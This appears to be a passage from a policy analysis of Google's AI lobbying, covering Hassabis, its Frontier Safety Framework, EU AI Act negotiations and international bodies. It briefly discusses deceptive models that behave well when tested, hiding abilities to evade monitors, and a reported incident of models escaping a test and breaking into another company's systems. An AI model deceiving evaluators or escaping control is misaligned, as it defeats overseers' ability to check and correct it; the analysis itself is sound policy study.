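Mallaby also found evidence that Hassabis's concern about safety is sincere. In *The Many Challenges of AI Safety*, he told the law professor Jack Goldsmith that Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google in 2014 on the conditions that Google would not put DeepMind's AI to military use and that an ethics committee separate from Google's leadership would oversee it. Mallaby says Google broke the agreement, and that from 2016 to 2019 Hassabis fought in secret for an independent safety board, in an effort called Project Mario, but did not get one. Mallaby learned of this from leaks, and Hassabis's general counsel tried to stop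 him publishing it, whereas a company feigning concern to improve its image would have wanted the story told.

Project Mario also shows that Google was already refusing an independent check on its AI several years before ChatGPT, though that check would have come from a board rather than a government.

Hassabis's conduct since then has been harder to reconcile with his beliefs. Mallaby points out that Hassabis was racing as fast as he could and releasing open-weight models, which are dangerous by his own analysis. Hassabis's defence is that staying loyal to the company keeps him in a position to argue for safety when it counts. Mallaby finds this flimsy and is willing to use the word "hypocrisy", but he doubts that the world would be safer if Hassabis resigned, because the other companies would go on racing.

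Demis Hassabis stepped down as head of Google DeepMind in August 2026, during a reorganisation that followed delayed models and prominent departures, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). He became Alphabet's chief scientist, eNCA reported in *Google-parent Alphabet shakes up AI division* (2026). He had published his proposal for a Standards Body only the month before, so the laboratory's continued support for it is uncertain.

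Mallaby also cites Ben Buchanan, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House. Buchanan recalled that laboratories across the industry did not resist the idea of regulation in 2023 and 2024 and, if anything, urged the government to act. This seems to count against the theory that companies oppose any costly rule. However, Mallaby concedes that the regulation of that period "wasn't really biting very much", and Goldsmith suspects that some companies wanted to be able to say, if something went wrong, that they had asked for rules. A company's response to a specific duty reveals more than its support for regulation in general, which commits it to little.

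### Whether Google's safeguards depend on its rivals

Google's Frontier Safety Framework, in which the company sets rules for itself, shows some of the signs one would expect if Google feared falling behind.

Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) called the protection of model weights a "collective-action problem", because one developer's security is worth much less to society if others do not follow. The two-company example has the same structure. In version 3.1 of the framework, the latest, Google DeepMind makes the same point about certain safeguards more generally. The point concerns what the safeguards can achieve and does not set a general condition under which Google would abandon them.

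However, some of the framework's requirements do depend on what other companies do. Google may accept greater misuse risk if a rival's model is equally capable and less protected. It may also judge its protection of a model's weights adequate if that protection matches or exceeds what other developers provide for comparable models. The same security standard applies to models that raise misalignment concerns.

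The wording on security has also become looser. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it might adjust its recommended security levels if, for example, a model was no more capable than widely available models "that have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Version 3.1 drops that condition and instead compares the model with public models that have weaker security. A company that feared falling behind would want that change, but the reasoning has some merit, because stealing Google's model gains a criminal little if an equivalent is easier to steal elsewhere.

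Release decisions about misalignment are an exception. Google lists several factors for judging whether safeguards against it are good enough, including their effectiveness, the scale of use and the model's inclinations. The list is not exhaustive, but it does not mention competitors' models. Treating misuse and misalignment differently makes sense for safety, because a criminal refused by Google's model may get the same help from another company's, while a misaligned Google model does additional harm however many misaligned models its rivals are running. The framework therefore makes real concessions to competition, but they are weakest on misalignment, the risk that Google's lobbying leaves out.

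### Google's lobbying before ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. If Google was resisting rules on its most general AI systems before then, competition with ChatGPT cannot have been the original reason.

The European Union provides a good test, because it was negotiating its AI Act at the time. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 classified AI systems by the risk of their intended use, and placed strict duties on "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and policing. It did not cover general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as large language models that people can adapt to many uses. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, introduced the concept of general-purpose AI in November 2021. In 2022 France, which then chaired the Council, proposed duties for the developers of such systems. These duties were lighter than those for high-risk uses, and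 developers would have checked their own compliance.

*The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023) traced Google's response through documents that the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory had obtained under freedom of information laws. In April 2022 Marian Croak, a Google vice president, argued at a Google-sponsored conference that general-purpose models should not have to meet the high-risk rules, and that responsibility should lie with whichever company adapted a model to a risky task. Google told the Commission that the French proposal "completely shifts the burden" to developers. In a paper of July 11, 2022, it wrote that some of the Act's requirements, such as those on data and transparency, "would be difficult or impossible to meet in practice" for general-purpose systems.

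*Big Tech Is Already Lobbying to Water Down Europe's AI Rules* (Perrigo, 2023) quotes a document from the same summer, in which Google called these systems "purpose neutral" and therefore not high-risk in themselves. Google warned that the high-risk label could harm consumers and hold back innovation.

Google was therefore opposing binding duties on developers at least seven months before ChatGPT appeared. Rivalry after ChatGPT cannot have started that part of the gap, though it may have widened it. The 2021 exchanges that Schyns reproduces involve Microsoft and Facebook, not Google, so they do not show that Google's opposition began earlier. The evidence on Google shows opposition rather than omission, because the dispute was about data, transparency and human oversight, not misalignment. DeepMind's concern about dangerous AI was older still. Mallaby recounts that Hassabis and Legg first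 bonded over a lecture in which Legg predicted that machines might threaten people.

Google's position in 2022 looks more like an attempt to avoid costs than a response to a rival, though an earlier rivalry with OpenAI, which had existed since 2015, might have played a role. The position would have spared every developer of general-purpose AI those costs, including Google's competitors, so it would have given Google no advantage over them. Microsoft, the main investor in OpenAI, wanted much the same, and told the Council in the autumn of 2022 that the Act did not need a section on general-purpose AI.

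Smaller companies would have borne much of the cost. The head of the European Digital SME Alliance told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some of its members to sign a letter against the new duties. The alliance advised them not to, because it saw no benefit for small businesses.

Google had a serious argument against the high-risk category. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, told Perrigo that a law built around particular uses was a poor fit for models with no inherent use, and that even their creators did not know everything they could do. This supports Google's complaint but not its solution. Critics replied that only the developers had real insight into how the models were trained. That matters especially for misalignment, which arises in training. A small firm that builds a recruitment tool on Google's model could hardly discover that the model had learned the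 wrong goal.

Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate influence, and its judgements about motive deserve some caution. The quotations, however, come from Google's own papers.

### Google's lobbying after ChatGPT

After ChatGPT's release, European legislators became more ambitious about regulating AI. In March 2023, the two members leading the Parliament's work proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. By June, the Parliament had agreed on separate duties for foundation models, its term for large models that others can build on.

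Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) describes Google's lobbying that autumn. In early September Google told national governments that the law should cover only the most capable foundation models, and only when used for high-risk purposes. In October the negotiators considered a top tier for models whose capabilities went beyond the state of the art and "may not yet be fully understood". Independent auditors would vet these models regularly, and developers would need a strong plan for reducing risk. Google asked the negotiators to reject the tier, comparing the approach to regulating the details of how a car is made instead of crash-testing the car.

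This episode helps distinguish the three mechanisms. The tier would have covered about ten providers, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. If Google had mainly feared falling behind its rivals, it should have welcomed a rule that bound them all. Its opposition fits better with a wish to avoid compliance costs. It also fits better with a wish to protect a leading position, since the tier would have burdened the leaders and spared start-ups such as France's Mistral.

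Microsoft faced the same competition but argued, in a paper dated October 13, that the Act should focus only on the most capable foundation models. It did so partly to free all the others from regulation, but its position still suggests that competition did not force Google to reject the tier.

The crash-test comparison resembles Walker's later preference for regulating outputs rather than inputs, so Google may have held this view sincerely for years. But outsiders usually set the standard for a crash test, and a car that fails can be kept off the market. Regular vetting by independent auditors is more like a crash test than a factory inspection, so the comparison supports at least part of what Google asked the negotiators to reject.

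It is less clear that ChatGPT hardened Google's position. The September paper conceded slightly more than Google had in 2022, since it accepted some rules for the most capable models. The proposals became stricter, and Google probably put more effort into resisting them. By mid-January 2023, Google had already held 28 recorded meetings on AI with members of the Parliament, more than any other organisation. In 2023 it also held ten recorded meetings with European commissioners and their staff, again the most of any organisation. These counts are incomplete, because most members of the Parliament report meetings voluntarily. Stricter proposals would also have attracted more lobbying even without a race.

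Corporate Europe Observatory also suspects a different commercial motive. It argues that talk of existential risk gave the companies access to politicians and drew attention away from the harm AI was already doing. On that theory, Google should have talked to legislators about misalignment as much as possible, but it does the reverse in its main policy papers. Critics can't treat both talk and silence as proof of self-interest unless they can say in advance when a company would choose each.

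### The commercial case for Google's 2026 proposal

The FARO proposal of June 2026 gives some support to the explanation that Google wants to protect its leading position. Google could afford a yearly audit and a detailed safety framework more easily than a small laboratory could. But a company would join only after it had built a frontier model, so most small developers would escape these costs. Google also releases open-weight models, and its framework allows it to decide that the benefits of an open release outweigh the risks. It would therefore have reasons both to support and to oppose a rule that made such releases impossible.

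Google was also not clearly in the lead that summer. *Book Review*, published in August, judged that OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX, Meta and four Chinese companies all had models better than Google's best. A company that is behind has good reason to want a rule that binds everyone ahead of it. The FARO therefore fits the fear of falling behind rather well, while Google's European lobbying fits a desire to avoid costs. Both motives are commercial, but anyone who uses one to explain 2023 and the other to explain 2026 needs to say why Google's motive changed.

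### When profit and belief point the same way

Someone who thinks Google is sincere could accept nearly all of this evidence, because people can profit from a policy and still believe their arguments for it. A Google lawyer, for example, could have opposed the European top tier both because it was expensive and because she thought auditors did not yet know how to examine the models in it.

Profit can also influence belief without anyone lying. People find it easier to accept arguments that suit their employer, and a company may promote those who already accept them. Mallaby told Goldsmith that a laboratory leader could have "two personalities", one wanting safety and the other wanting to win, and that the balance differs from person to person. He considers Sam Altman of OpenAI the most inclined to accelerate under pressure and Dario Amodei of Anthropic the most inclined towards safety, and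 he placed Hassabis between them.

In a large company, profit may instead determine which sincere beliefs reach the government. Legg said publicly that AGI should be regulated, Pichai said that the biggest risk could be missing out, and they may both have meant it. If Google's policy office passes on Pichai's view more often than Legg's, the company's lobbying will depart from its research even though everyone is honest. This seems at least as likely as deliberate deception, and the commercial explanation would still be largely correct, because Google's interests would have determined which view the government heard.

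The European documents cannot show whether Google acted from sincere belief or self-interest. Google said that duties on developers would be unworkable, but those duties would also have cost it money, so either motive could explain its letter.

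## The belief that misalignment is a research problem

Under the research-problem explanation, Google leaves misalignment out of the rules it requests because it sincerely believes that such rules would not yet work.

The best argument for that belief goes as follows:

1. No accepted test shows that a capable model is aligned.
2. A binding rule needs something that an inspector can check.
3. A rule written too early would fix the wrong methods in law.
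4. Most of the people who could find better methods work in the AI laboratories.
5. Research should therefore come first, and rules later.

The first premise is true. A deceptive model would give an examiner the same answers as an honest one while it thought someone was checking. In 2025, even Google DeepMind had no safeguard to suggest for models that could evade its monitor.

The third premise is also plausible. If a law required every developer to use such a monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, it would protect people only while models reasoned in words that people could follow. If someone then invented a faster design that did not reason in readable words, the law would have to either forbid the design or require a monitor that no longer detected anything. Something similar has already happened with computing power. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk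 if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and by early 2025 developers were complaining that more and more models would cross that threshold.

### Too early or too late

In its June 2026 white paper, Google appeals to the Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar who described it in 1980. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they cannot foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Google concludes that the federal government should solve the dilemma with "data-driven regulatory approaches, not guesswork".

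Data help with only half of the dilemma. They make a technology's effects easier to foresee, but the technology becomes harder to change while a government collects them. This difficulty is especially serious for misalignment, because a deceptive model would produce reassuring data, and a company might be using the model throughout its business before anyone noticed.

Shah and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" about severe harm, and they choose precaution. They also assume that AI capabilities will not make large, sudden jumps, so developers can discover their mistakes along the way. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Google's Safety Plan*, doubts that this assumption is safe, because even a model that improves smoothly could change its behaviour abruptly once a new strategy starts to work. He also worries that decisions that look beneficial now could leave people no longer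 able to steer. A government that waits for data makes the same assumption as Shah and colleagues, and it usually reacts more slowly than a laboratory.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, and the FARO's flexibility suits that advice. That flexibility is a reason to set up the regulator early, but not a reason to leave misalignment off the list of things it should work on.

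### "Never" and "not yet"

The belief has two versions. In the first, misalignment is a technical fault that engineers will fix, so it is never a matter for law. In the second, it is not yet a matter for law because nobody knows what to require.

It is hard to find anyone at Google who holds the "never" version. Google writes that AI is "too important not to regulate, and too important not to regulate well". Legg, Shah and colleagues, and Hassabis all favour some form of governance, and Hassabis's tests for deception would deal with misalignment directly.

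The "not yet" version is closer to Walker's remark that the industry has no consensus on standards. In the Frazier and Walker interview transcript, he asks, "What does good look like for these tools?" He was replying to a question about loss of control, but the remark applies equally to every other danger from frontier models. In the white paper, Google also applies the argument to frontier safety in general and would rely on companies' own procedures "until substantive benchmarks and standards exist".

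Neither Walker in the interview nor Google in the white paper says that misalignment in particular has to wait for research. The claim that Google's policy office believes this is an inference from their more general remarks.

Google's requests in other areas weaken this inference. It wants the FARO to develop scientific benchmarks for cyberattacks and CBRN weapons, so it treats missing science there as a reason for a regulator to start work. If it thinks the science of misalignment is even less mature, one would expect it to ask for more work on misalignment, not to leave it out.

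A defender of Google could reasonably reply that testers can find out whether a model is able to help with a cyberattack by giving it hacking tasks, whereas misalignment depends on what a model is inclined to do, which is much harder to measure. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework partly avoids this problem by basing its tracked level for misalignment on what a model is able to do. A regulator could apply the same test to every developer's models without having to determine whether any of them was aligned. A model might hide its ability to evade oversight, but tests of hacking ability have the same weakness.

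Hassabis's version of "not yet" avoids this weakness because he proposes setting up the institution without waiting for the science and adding the penalty once the science is ready.

### Rules that need no test for alignment

The second premise is true in that an inspector needs something to check, but it doesn't have to be the model's alignment. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation.

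They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. For process rules they draw the opposite conclusion, because such rules produce the understanding that is missing. They list fifteen goals for regulation of this kind, and several of them would help with misalignment:

- Developers would register frontier systems with the government, including systems they use only internally.
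- Independent outsiders would assess the risks and report on what access they had, what methods they used and what they found.
- Developers would document whether they have procedures for shutting a system down.
- Developers would report serious incidents promptly.
- The law would protect and reward employees who report violations.

An inspector can check whether a company reported an incident on time without knowing why the model misbehaved. According to Casper and colleagues, the EU had fully adopted nine of the fifteen goals by February 2025 and partly adopted five. The United States had adopted one, a government institute for AI safety, and had proposals that partly covered two more.

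Casper and colleagues also argue that a government that waits for evidence will receive a biased selection of it. Their example is Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Companies also have a legal reason not to investigate too closely, since lawyers commonly advise them not to write down dangers that an opponent could use in court. This bias makes the fourth premise an argument for compulsory disclosure, because if most of the expertise is in the laboratories, outsiders depend on what the laboratories choose to reveal.

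The most provocative part of their paper compares calls for "evidence-based" AI policy with the tobacco industry's campaign for delay. They print a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress on tobacco next to a 2024 letter opposing a California AI bill, and invite the reader to guess which is which. The comparison is unfair to Google in one respect, because tobacco companies denied that their product was dangerous, while Google DeepMind has written at length about the danger of its own. But the main argument does not depend on bad faith, since even an honest request for more evidence can delay the rules that would have produced that evidence.

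The best reply is that some process rules do more harm than extra paperwork, which is the only harm Casper and colleagues see in a threshold that covers too many companies. They call that harm practically negligible. This is true of registering a model, but letting outsiders inspect a model's weights is also a process rule by their definition, and it makes theft of the weights more likely. Reports and repeated evaluations take time from safety researchers, who are scarce. A process rule may also give false comfort, as the FARO's procedural audits could.

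Casper and colleagues answer the complaint about cost by pointing out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most burdensome measures, such as risk assessments and staged deployment. This is a good answer for those measures, but it doesn't cover deep access for outsiders. The complaint therefore has some force against the most intrusive duties, but very little against incident reports or disclosure.

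Some of the people Casper and colleagues criticise might agree. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, which they quote, calls for a high standard of evidence only before governments adopt "highly committal policy". Reporting incidents involves little commitment. (Casper and colleagues object that five of the seventeen did not disclose their ties to industry.) Google says it has supported American state laws requiring safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting, so it does not believe that all rules have to wait for the science.

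### Loss of control in the EU's code of practice

The EU tried to regulate misalignment before the science was mature. The AI Act places broad duties on developers of general-purpose AI, and a code of practice gives them a way to show that they comply. According to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025), the European Commission chose independent experts to draft the code, which was due by May 2, 2025. They missed that deadline, and the Commission published the final version in July.

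*EU AI Act*, from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, reports that the third draft required developers of the most capable models to assess four risks: cyber offence, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The final code kept all four. Under the code, a developer writes a safety framework, evaluates its models, reports the results to the Commission's AI Office and investigates serious incidents, but there is no alignment test that every model must pass. This is process regulation in Casper and colleagues' sense, and it applies to misalignment through the loss-of-control risk.

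Several organisations did object that the science was immature. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT 2024), an American civil liberties group, called loss of control "still quite fuzzily conceptualised" and saw no clear evidence of severe risk. It feared that work on such risks would divert resources from more obvious ones. Hugging Face called cyber offence by far the most concrete of the four risks. In comments on the first draft, it had complained that the code gave too much space to remote and speculative risks, "following definitions put forward by some large developers".

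These objections show that people can sincerely hold the argument from immature science without owning a frontier laboratory. But the objections look weaker since July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face itself. The complaint about large developers also suggests that some of them had helped to put speculative risks on the agenda.

### What Google objected to

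Google's objections are public partly because German law requires lobbyists to file their papers. According to Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle* (2025), an entry in the German register of lobbyists, Google Germany submitted six papers on the code between October 2024 and February 2025. Three of those from February show its priorities:

- *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* is a two-page brief for the finance ministry.
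- *AI Act Code of Practice* is a one-page brief in German for members of the Bundestag.
- *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* is a seven-page joint paper by several unnamed model developers, which Google sent to the digital ministry.

Google presumably endorsed the joint paper, since it filed it, but the companies warn that the text may not fully express any one member's views. It contains the most detailed requests:

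| Provision in the second draft | What the companies wanted | Their reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting copyright holders' opt-outs from AI training | Removal | Unclear technical standards |
| Disclosing details of a model's size, training and data | Broad categories and general statements | Trade secrets and security |
| Assessing large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk | Removal | It depends on how a model is deployed and is hard to measure in the model itself |
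| Giving outside evaluators deep access to models | Access only through an API, which lets evaluators query a model but not examine its internals | Security and intellectual property |
| Repeating evaluations every six months | New evaluations only after material changes | Safety staff have more useful work to do |
| Checking whether a company follows its own safety framework | Removal | Unclear benefit, and other reports cover the same ground |

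None of the three papers objects to including loss of control. In its two-page brief, Google complains of "legally and technically unsound safety requirements" but does not name misalignment. The brief is mostly about copyright, trade secrets, compulsory outside assessments and reporting burdens. One of the other filings, which is 102 pages long, could contain further objections, but a company would normally put its most important objections in a brief for legislators.

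The request about discrimination is the most informative. The companies argued that this risk was especially difficult to measure in a model, which is an argument that the science is immature. They also made this argument more generally, warning that the code could restrict "the development of emerging best practices" and that its cybersecurity section relied on untested controls. But they did not apply it to loss of control, which is at least as hard to measure, and in the passage about discrimination they asked for no other risk to be removed.

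The companies' objection to deep access is even harder to reconcile with a belief in research first. The second draft would have given outside evaluators "grey-box" and "white-box" access, meaning partial or full access to a model's internals. The companies called this "a red line" and also wanted to stop outside assessors from publishing their results. Their concern about security is reasonable, because a criminal who stole the weights could remove the model's safeguards. But a deceptive model can behave well whenever someone queries it, so evaluators who can only send queries may miss the problem. *Pitfalls* shares all three of its authors with an earlier paper, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. If the science of misalignment is immature, giving more researchers a close look at the most capable models is one of the best ways to improve it. A company that trusted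 only its own researchers with its models could still sincerely believe in research first, but everyone else would have to wait for results they couldn't check.

The companies also wrote that it would be disproportionate to impose rules on developers that deploy their models internally. They gave the legal reason that the AI Act already covers deployers. Leaving out such rules would still matter for misalignment, because a misaligned model could do a great deal of damage inside the company that built it.

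The drafters made some concessions. *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, from the German think tank cep, concluded that the third draft severely restricted external audits and replaced regular reassessments with occasional ones. Discrimination was no longer among the four risks that every developer had to assess. Industry groups wanted further concessions, and Euronews (2025) quoted the Computer & Communications Industry Association, to which Google belongs, complaining of "burdensome external risk assessments". Cost is unlikely to have prevented Google from complying. Miles Brundage, in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, judged that big companies could mostly meet even the most intensive requirements of that earlier, stricter draft.

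Google has since dropped at least one of these objections, if it ever shared the companies' view. In February 2025 the companies wanted to delete the check on whether a developer follows its own safety framework, saying that the check resembled a compliance audit. In June 2026 Google proposed a yearly audit of whether developers follow their frameworks. The objection was not based on the science of misalignment, and nothing suggests that Google dropped it because that science had progressed.

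### The terms on which Google signed

Google announced on July 30, 2025 that it would sign the code. It signed in full, according to MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025). It had other options. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that Meta refused to sign and that xAI signed only the section on safety and security, so xAI had to show in other ways that it met the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

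If Google considered misalignment unfit for regulation, it would have had the most trouble with the code's safety section. Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* instead lists concerns about departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets. The concern about approvals could include safety testing, but Google described it as a matter of speed and competitiveness and did not suggest that the tests were unscientific.

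Signing shows that Google can accept a process rule on loss of control while the science is immature. It does not prove that Google wanted the rule, because the AI Act would have applied to Google anyway and signing was probably the easiest way to comply, especially for a company that already had a safety framework. Since Google accepted the rule, any belief it has in "not yet" must be about substantive rules, such as a pass mark for alignment. That would explain why the FARO proposal contains no such pass mark, but not why Google left loss of control out of its own list of frontier risks for the United States a year after signing a code that names it.

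Google also objects in much the same way when misalignment is not at issue. Responding to the first draft of a later EU code on labelling AI-generated content, Google complained that some requirements had no basis in the AI Act and that the draft was disproportionate and too prescriptive. These could be sincere views about good lawmaking or a lawyer's usual arguments against an expensive rule, but they do not depend on a belief about whether researchers can tell an aligned model from a deceptive one.

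## Deferring binding rules to international bodies

The international-deferral explanation is that Google is holding out for binding rules from an international body. The argument for doing this has three steps:

1. An AI system can do harm far from the country where its developer built it.
2. A strict rule in one country drives development to countries with weaker rules.
3. So only a rule that all the leading AI countries share can work.

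Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, quotes Hassabis making the first point, that the world needs international standards for the design and use of AI systems because they can spread around the world no matter where people build them. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, add that a national rule may fail even at home, because people there can use foreign systems and be harmed by foreign accidents. On the second step, they worry less about companies moving abroad than about governments choosing weak rules because AI promises large geopolitical advantages.

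A developer can't escape a rule on sales, such as the EU's AI Act, by moving to another country, which weakens the second step. But such a rule doesn't cover a misaligned model that a foreign company uses only on its own computers. There is therefore a case for international rules, though it is less clear that countries should wait for them before passing their own.

### A panel, a laboratory and an inspectorate

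In October 2023, shortly before the first AI Safety Summit in Britain, Hassabis set out a sequence of international bodies. *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis* (Milmo, 2023) reports his warning that the world could not afford to delay its response. He wanted to start with something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, followed by an AI safety equivalent of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory that its member countries fund together. OODA Loop, a consultancy's news site, quotes his last step, an equivalent "one day of the IAEA, which actually audits these things". Inspectors from the IAEA, the International Atomic Energy Agency, check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

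Only the last of these bodies would have checked what anyone was doing, and Hassabis gave no date for it. In climate policy, governments created the IPCC in 1988 but did not agree on binding emissions targets until 1997. At that pace, binding rules on AI would arrive in about 2032. In 2025 Hassabis thought AGI was perhaps five to ten years away, so the rules might come too late to affect how companies built it.

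The CERN proposal, which Hassabis still favoured in 2024 according to *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024), could be much stricter than it sounds. Wasil points out that a joint laboratory would end the race to AGI only if governments banned AGI research everywhere else and could detect secret projects. Under such a ban, Google would have to hand over the work for which it bought DeepMind. Without one, a CERN for AI would be a useful research centre, but Google and its rivals could carry on as before.

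An IAEA for AI would have the power to inspect but probably not to punish. Wasil explains that the IAEA can only investigate, report its findings and make recommendations, and that enforcement depends on governments and the UN Security Council. After inspectors found Iran in breach of its obligations, the Security Council imposed sanctions, which led to a deal that the United States later abandoned. The equivalent body for chemical weapons suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, but Russia's support for Syria in the Security Council prevented stronger measures. The problem could be worse for AI, because the two leading AI countries, the United States and China, both have Security Council vetoes.

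Analysts also disagree about whether inspectors could find anything. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) argues that IAEA-style verification would fail because AI is intangible and hard to contain. Ho and colleagues are more hopeful because training an advanced model takes a lot of computing power, so inspectors could look for large data centres. But they also cite estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, which would make dangerous training runs easier to hide over time. An inspector who found a large training run would still not know whether the resulting model was deceptive.

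### What the 2023 paper proposed

Three of the eleven authors of *International Institutions for Advanced AI* worked at Google DeepMind, including Dafoe. The others came from universities, OpenAI and elsewhere. They proposed four bodies, which could be new or could grow out of existing organisations:

| Body | Precedents | Powers | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | IPCC | Assesses evidence and builds agreement among experts; cannot give orders to companies | Little research to assess; political interference |
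| Advanced AI Governance Organization | IAEA; International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Sets safety standards, helps countries apply them and might monitor compliance | Slow standard-setting; persuading countries to join |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries | Develops or buys advanced AI and shares it; could reserve access for countries that accept the rules | Spreading dangerous technology |
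| AI Safety Project | CERN | Researches safety, including misalignment; cannot give orders to companies | Getting access to companies' models; taking researchers away from the laboratories |

Only the Governance Organization's work would involve rules, and it would affect companies mainly through their governments. Ho and colleagues compare it to ICAO, which sets standards for aviation. Countries can close their airspace to flights from places that ICAO has not certified, so an airline there would lose its routes without ICAO fining it. Governments could likewise refuse AI from uncertified countries.

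This makes the paper poor support for deferral. An international standard of this kind needs national laws to take effect, and Ho and colleagues also expect governments to make domestic rules on AI. They say nothing about delaying those rules until an international body exists. They also suggest that smaller groups of leading AI countries may have to deal with urgent risks first, because broad agreement takes too long.

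The laboratory did not turn the paper into a request either. Ho (2023) summarised the proposals on Google DeepMind's website in *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, listed their practical difficulties and called for more discussion. The paper shows that some of the laboratory's staff took international rules seriously, but not that Google was lobbying for them.

### Three readings of deferral

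Someone who says that AI rules should be international could mean any of three things.

A company's call to leave binding rules to international bodies can be read in three ways. The principled reading is that the company wants binding rules but thinks international ones must come first because national ones fail. Another is that it benefits from delay and so names a forum that cannot act soon. The third is that it wants a rule in its own country that other countries then recognise, so that it has to satisfy only one regulator.

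| | Principled sequencing | Postponement | Export of a home standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| In international forums | Asks for binding terms, and says who would enforce them | Praises cooperation but supports only voluntary terms | Asks other countries to accept tests done at home |
| On national rules | Opposes them until there is an agreement, then supports laws to carry it out | Opposes them, and finds new objections if an agreement comes close | Wants one at home, and resists different ones abroad |
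| If the forum fails | Looks for another way to get a binding rule | Keeps waiting | Loses little, since the home rule is the main aim |

Principled sequencing needs an extra assumption. In the earlier two-company example for the commercial explanation, Google got 1 with no law and 2.5 − 3*s* with an American law, where *s* is the share of its prospects that depends on a foreign rival outside the law. An international rule would bind that rival too, so Google would get 2.5.

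Suppose Google hopes for an international rule. If the rule arrives, Google gets 2.5 whether or not America already had a law. If it never arrives, Google gets 2.5 − 3*s* with the American law and 1 without it. So the law makes a difference only when the hope is disappointed, and Google should want it if *s* is below one half, however likely the international rule may be. (Counting the years of waiting would not change this, since the law is also better than nothing during those years.)

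The hope of an international rule is therefore a reason to wait only if a national law would make that rule less likely, and usually much less likely. If *s* is one quarter, the American law is worth 1.75 on its own. If there is a 60 per cent chance of an agreement without the law, waiting is worth 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.9. Passing the law is worth more unless it cuts the chance of an agreement below 20 per cent. If the chance without the law is under 50 per cent, passing the law is better even if it reduces that chance to zero.

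Ho and colleagues warn that if like-minded countries act early by forming a "governance club", other countries may be harder to enlist later. But a national law can also give other governments something to copy, so acting early could either hinder or help international cooperation.

### Google's record in international forums

Several forums have dealt with AI since 2023, and their power over companies varies:

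| Forum | Could it bind companies? | Google's position |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | No; companies made promises and faced no penalties | Signed: voluntary terms |
| Council of Europe's AI convention, 2024 | Only through national law | No known public position |
| G7 process, since 2023 | No; it has produced principles and a code of conduct | Reports under the code: voluntary terms |
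| Technical standards bodies such as ISO | Only if a law, regulator or contract requires the standard | Supports their standards as a basis for rules |
| US and China talks, 2026 | Not so far; a treaty could do so through national law | No known public position |

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds for unacceptable risk. Google DeepMind had issued the first version of its framework a few days earlier. *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares nine sets of frontier AI rules, counts 20 signatories and places the Seoul commitments among the lightest. CSIS suggests that the companies probably negotiated the terms in the weeks beforehand. It also cautions that a company may prefer light terms because it wants flexibility rather than to do as little as possible about safety.

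The Council of Europe's convention offered the clearest chance to support a binding treaty on AI. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU, and countries outside Europe can also join the convention. The convention binds governments, which choose whether to apply its duties directly to private companies or deal with them by other means. A company committed to binding international rules might have campaigned for the direct option. Google does not appear to have taken a public position, and its 2026 white paper discusses international recognition without mentioning the convention. This is only weak evidence against principled sequencing, because the convention is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and a company could think it is the wrong treaty for dealing with misalignment.

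Google has focused more on the G7. It discussed deceptive alignment in its 2025 report to the OECD, which was part of the G7's voluntary process. At the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Canada's prime minister agreed that the United States could lead one, but the meeting produced no binding commitments.

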